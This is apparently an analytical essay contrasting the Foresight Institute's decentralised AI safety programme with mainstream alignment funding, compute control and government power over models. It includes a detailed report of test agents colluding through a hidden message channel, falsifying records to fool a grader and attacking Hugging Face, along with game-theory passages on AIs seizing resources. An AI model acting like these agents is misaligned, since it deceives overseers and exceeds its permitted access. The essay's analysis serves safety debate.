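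The Cooperative AI Foundation's work falls between the decentralised approach and that of mainstream alignment organisations. It recently presented CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that get AI agents to cooperate, and hosted a talk on auditing groups of agents for collusion. Its record of awards includes an earlier grant of $500,000 for a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on the theory of cooperation. Its 2026 call excluded AI for negotiation, but it had already given $213,707 to a Harvard project on negotiation in humanitarian crises.

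Mainstream funders also pay for work that would fit easily into Foresight's programme. The Alignment Project supports the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of self-interested parties. One of their subjects is AI that can deliberately forget. A person can't choose to forget a trade secret, so its owner won't show it before being paid, and the buyer won't pay before seeing it. An AI could inspect the secret, decide whether to buy it, and erase it from memory if it declined.

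The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropic partners, has paid for work on decentralised oversight. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to the Institute for Decentralized AI for a project on overseeing large networks of agents without a central controller.

### Who should hold the computing power

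The Foresight Institute wants individuals and communities to own AI hardware, which fits its long attachment to openness. According to the institute, its co-founder Christine Peterson coined the term "open source software" in 1998. People who prioritise misalignment often want much tighter control, at least of the largest machines.

Shapira (2026), who evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes that its donor Jaan Tallinn would like to see measures including certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, committees that could veto the release of big models, and global off switches. All of these are easier to enforce when few organisations own the hardware, because inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than if it were spread across people's homes.

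The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a home computer can run a good model but can't train a leading one. That compatibility may not last. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that a company can put safeguards around a model on its own servers, but anyone with a copy of an open model can train its safeguards out. Leicht also expects today's most dangerous abilities to eventually be available in open models on consumer hardware, unless somebody intervenes. If this takes two years, society has two years to prepare its defences after a dangerous ability first appears.

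Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed d/acc in a 2023 essay as a middle way. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines and air filters against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and tools for checking claims. Foresight's agenda includes much of this. But d/acc relies less on bargaining between AIs, and some of its protections, such as air filters, work regardless of the AIs' goals.

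Buterin has also been open to more central control. In a second essay in 2025, he suggested that if milder measures such as legal liability weren't enough, industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. This would make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only a rival's chips.

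This fits Foresight's plans for local compute, since people could own their machines while the world could still stop the data centres. But Foresight should dislike that all three bodies would have to sign, because any one of them could halt the world's data centres by refusing.

### Where the money goes

According to Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), AI safety grantmakers direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Foresight's budget is around $3 million, at most about 1.5% of that, and part of it goes to longevity and nanotechnology.

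Foresight's grants are also much smaller, typically $30,000 to $100,000. That may pay for a prototype or for one researcher for part of a year, but not for a team. The AI Safety Fund's latest 11 grants averaged over $450,000. The Alignment Project has raised £27 million and funded 60 projects in its first round. Those grants would average £450,000 if it spent everything on them, but the true average is presumably lower because a second round is planned.

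The bigger programmes depend partly on the companies whose products they study. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. These companies know the problems well and have good reasons to want them solved, but a fund with such partners is unlikely to sponsor research into whether they have too much power. Foresight is freer to fund that research, though it relies on a handful of large donors.

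In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to accommodate Foresight's concerns by adding separate groups of evaluators for two values, freedom and fairness. The fund thought evaluators who had to reach a political consensus might neglect values that only one side champions. Its *S-Process Tracks* defines a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. Shapira writes that the freedom track will appeal to readers who liked Buterin's account of d/acc.

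The three freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million of the $34.33 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, far more than the $2–4 million the fund had expected, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). But applications aimed only at freedom received just $1.11 million from all the evaluators combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants regulation to buy time for alignment, received $1.56 million through the freedom track. Foresight received $142,000 through the same track, which was most of the $175,000 it got in the round.

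In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025), a freedom evaluator, reports staying mainly focused on organisations that help ensure "AI does not kill everyone". This is consistent with valuing freedom, because people must survive to be free. A donor can therefore take concentrated power seriously and still give most of the money to people working on misalignment.

Foresight overlaps with mainstream alignment organisations more in whom it funds than in its strategy. Its list of grantees includes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR AI, MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, and Nora Ammann of PIBBSS, a group that draws on the study of biological and social systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended funding for all four organisations in 2025. Chandler Smith, who had a Foresight grant to study collusion, worked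 at the Cooperative AI Foundation and spoke at its November 2026 seminar on how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

Foresight's list doesn't describe the projects or give amounts, so it can't show that these organisations share Foresight's preference for a multipolar world. They may simply have had a good proposal on security or forecasting.

### When an AI would rather trade

Foresight's approach assumes that powerful AIs will usually do better by trading than by taking. Whether they do depends partly on how much they would lose in a conflict. If an AI could gain 10 by trading with people or 100 by seizing what they own, it would do better by trading only if the conflict would lose it more than 90. These losses include whatever the fighting destroys, retaliation by others, and the risk of defeat.

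Progress in AI is likely to make these numbers worse. If the AI learns to do most of what it used to buy from people, its gain from trade might fall to 1, and its losses from a conflict would then have to exceed 99 to deter it. If it also gets better at fighting, those losses might fall from 95 to 60. Economists point out that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything, because its time and resources are limited. This suggests that the AI would still gain something from trade, but a small gain is a weak reason to keep the peace.

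Repeated trade gives an AI a better reason to trade rather than seize. If an AI earns 10 a year from trade and values each year's income 10% less than the last, its future trade is worth about 100. That can make trade as attractive as a seizure that yields 100, even if the AI would lose nothing in the conflict. However, this holds only if the seizure yields nothing more later. If the AI could take over the farms and factories and run them itself, it would keep earning from them too.

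Foresight's main answer is that others would defend the victim. In an example with five equally strong AIs, one or more of them can attack and share the 100. Each AI that stays out of the attack helps defend the victim, which reduces the attackers' winnings by a fixed amount. The table compares each attacker's gain with the 10 it could earn by trading.

| Number of attackers | Each defender imposes a cost of 25 | Each defender imposes a cost of 40 |
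|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −60 |
| 2 | 12.5 | −10 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |

With the weaker defence, no AI would attack alone, but any two would gain by attacking together. The stronger defence raises that number to four. Collusion remains a danger with better defences, but it requires more AIs, which makes it harder to hide and gives more of them a chance to refuse.

The defenders also have to be willing to fight, but defence takes resources, and every AI would prefer to leave it to the others. *Gaming the Future* suggests that agents could commit to defence in advance by letting others read their code, but nobody knows how to read the intentions of today's models reliably enough for that.

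### The Hugging Face attack

The best evidence so far on collusion comes from an accident during a hacking test called ExploitGym, on which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

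It happened in stages:

1. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages.
2. One agent began leaving messages by creating folders in the store, which took no more permission than installing a package. Within a few hours, over 50 agents had joined in.
3. The agents worked out how the test generated its flags, which would have let them all pass. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly.
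4. Hundreds of agents looked for a general way to fool this grader. Some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to falsify their records.
5. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet. The agents hoped to find clues there about how the grader worked, and the next day hundreds of them attacked.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others acted as recruiters, finding agents with little budget left and pressing them to volunteer. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for the name of an agent that had refused,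 so that people could honour it.

People who put alignment first can point out that the agents had the best chance of checking one another, and almost none did. A defence that fails if four in five AIs collude is little use if nine in ten do. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

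Foresight can reply that these agents were very different from the independent parties it has in mind, because they ran on a few models from one company and were all trying to beat the same test. Agents working for rival owners would have had more reason to report one another. This is a fair point, and it fits the finding by Schneider and Schramm, the forecasting researchers Foresight funded, that copies of one model are poor at correcting each other. But nobody has shown that more varied agents would have behaved better, and if most agents end up running on a handful of models, conditions might be quite like those in OpenAI's test.

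The 90% figure also needs care because the 533 agents had already spent hours cooperating with others, mostly on ways to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6% of them ever used the board. The attack shows how fast collusion can spread among agents already in contact, but it is weaker evidence of how a randomly chosen agent would respond to an invitation.

Foresight's case is stronger on security. Agents shouldn't need the ability to leave messages for strangers in order to install packages. A system built on object capabilities could have given each agent a reference that let it only read approved packages, which would have closed the main channel. That might not have been enough, because the agents had other, less important channels, and the group eventually gained administrator access to the store.

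The agents' attempts at falsifying records are a problem for any scheme of mutual monitoring. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another, though as far as the investigators could tell these were all small tests. Foresight has asked for logs that nobody can secretly change, but such logs protect an entry only after it is written and would not stop an agent from recording a false one.

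The incident also suggests that a group of agents may not stay decentralised. Nobody appointed a leader, yet one agent soon sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and more through its subordinates. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Its share later shrank as other coordinators emerged, and the agents sometimes came into conflict. They did not find a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied, so it is hard to tell how much their organisation achieved.

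Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. This was a separate owner defending its own property, much as Foresight would want, but it took two days. By then many of the agents' runs had ended for reasons METR couldn't establish.

Both sides can agree that outside investigators are needed. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. A reader in the LessWrong discussion where the question about the virtuous agent came up wanted investigators with the access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

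### Attack, defence and a slow loss of influence

A multipolar world could fail through attacks as well as collusion. A defender has to protect every weak point, while an attacker may need just one. If 100 computer systems each have a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. A world with many capable AIs would also have many more possible attackers.

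The best reply is to limit the damage from any one failure. On average, the attack above breaks into one system out of 100. That is a disaster if the systems share passwords and connections, but it does little harm if each system is in a sealed compartment of the kind seL4 provides.

Compartmentalisation works much better for software than for biology. A virus that escapes in one city can infect the rest of the world, and people can't be isolated from one another for long. Foresight's answer to such threats is the active shield described in *Gaming the Future*, but this would need far more surveillance than the rest of its programme.

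Defenders may also need a head start over attackers. Anthropic kept access to Mythos tightly limited because of its hacking ability, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Such a delay gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but it is possible only because one company controls the model. A short delay could probably fit within Foresight's programme. A delay that lasted for years, or one where the company or a government chose which defenders got help, would be harder to reconcile with it.

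The third objection is that people could lose their influence without any attack. Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and colleagues argued in 2025 that this could happen gradually, as AI took over the jobs that now make people necessary. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, which gives people some power even where their formal rights are weak. A government that got its revenue and its army from machines would have less reason to listen to its people.

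People could lose their power through differences in growth rates alone. If AI-run businesses start with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%, they would make up half of the economy in about 20 years. Human incomes would have risen the whole time, and every deal along the way could be voluntary and Pareto-preferred.

This is the hardest objection for Foresight, because it applies even if the defences hold and nobody cheats. The natural reply is that people should own the AIs, which would give them the income from AI businesses and some of the bargaining power. That view supports Foresight's interest in local compute and Drexler's proposal to give everyone a share of the resources of space. But ownership may not be enough, because an owner who follows an AI's advice on every decision still receives the profits but no longer really runs the business.

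Mainstream alignment doesn't solve this problem either. An obedient AI would replace workers and soldiers just as thoroughly as a disobedient one, and perhaps sooner, because employers would trust it more. A central authority could in principle protect everyone else's position, but only if the people who controlled it wanted to.

### Who can switch off a model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave Foresight an example of concentrated control when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way to get around the models' safeguards.

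Anthropic switched both models off for everybody instead of trying to sort customers by nationality, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The article calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular leading model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and that the order hadn't specified the government's security concerns. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

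Two weeks later the department let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos again. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reported that these were major American companies and government agencies. The department withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

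Foresight sees the episode as an argument for local compute. Users around the world lost access because of a single letter, with no public evidence behind it, and large, well-connected organisations got it back first. A researcher running an open model on their own machine would have kept access.

Supporters of central control can use the same facts. A single company ran the model that the government considered dangerous, so the government was able to stop it within hours. If the weights had been on thousands of private computers, nobody could have recalled them. Which argument matters more depends on how dangerous the models were, and the government never published enough for outsiders to judge. The quick reversal suggests that the order was either unnecessary or badly designed, but even a better-designed power to block a model would give its holder power over everyone who uses the model.

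Leicht expects governments to take much more control of AI regardless of what anyone prefers, and thinks that control could last. A state with the leading AI could use it to monitor chip factories and data centres and spot competitors early. Owning a large printing press, by contrast, doesn't help anyone stop others from printing. Leicht proposes dividing control of AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies.

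This is close to what Peterson, Miller and Duettmann admired in the US Constitution, but it starts from a state that already has the technology, whereas Foresight would prefer that the state never acquired it. It also addresses a weakness in Foresight's plans. In an essay that Belshaw summarises in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Alex Chalmers argues that decentralisation works only inside a framework that can coordinate local groups and step in when something goes wrong. With its insurance proposals, Foresight is trying to build part of such a framework for AI companies. Its plans for home clusters have nothing similar yet, so if somebody used a cluster to run a model with its safeguards removed, it isn't clear who would notice or have the right to stop it.
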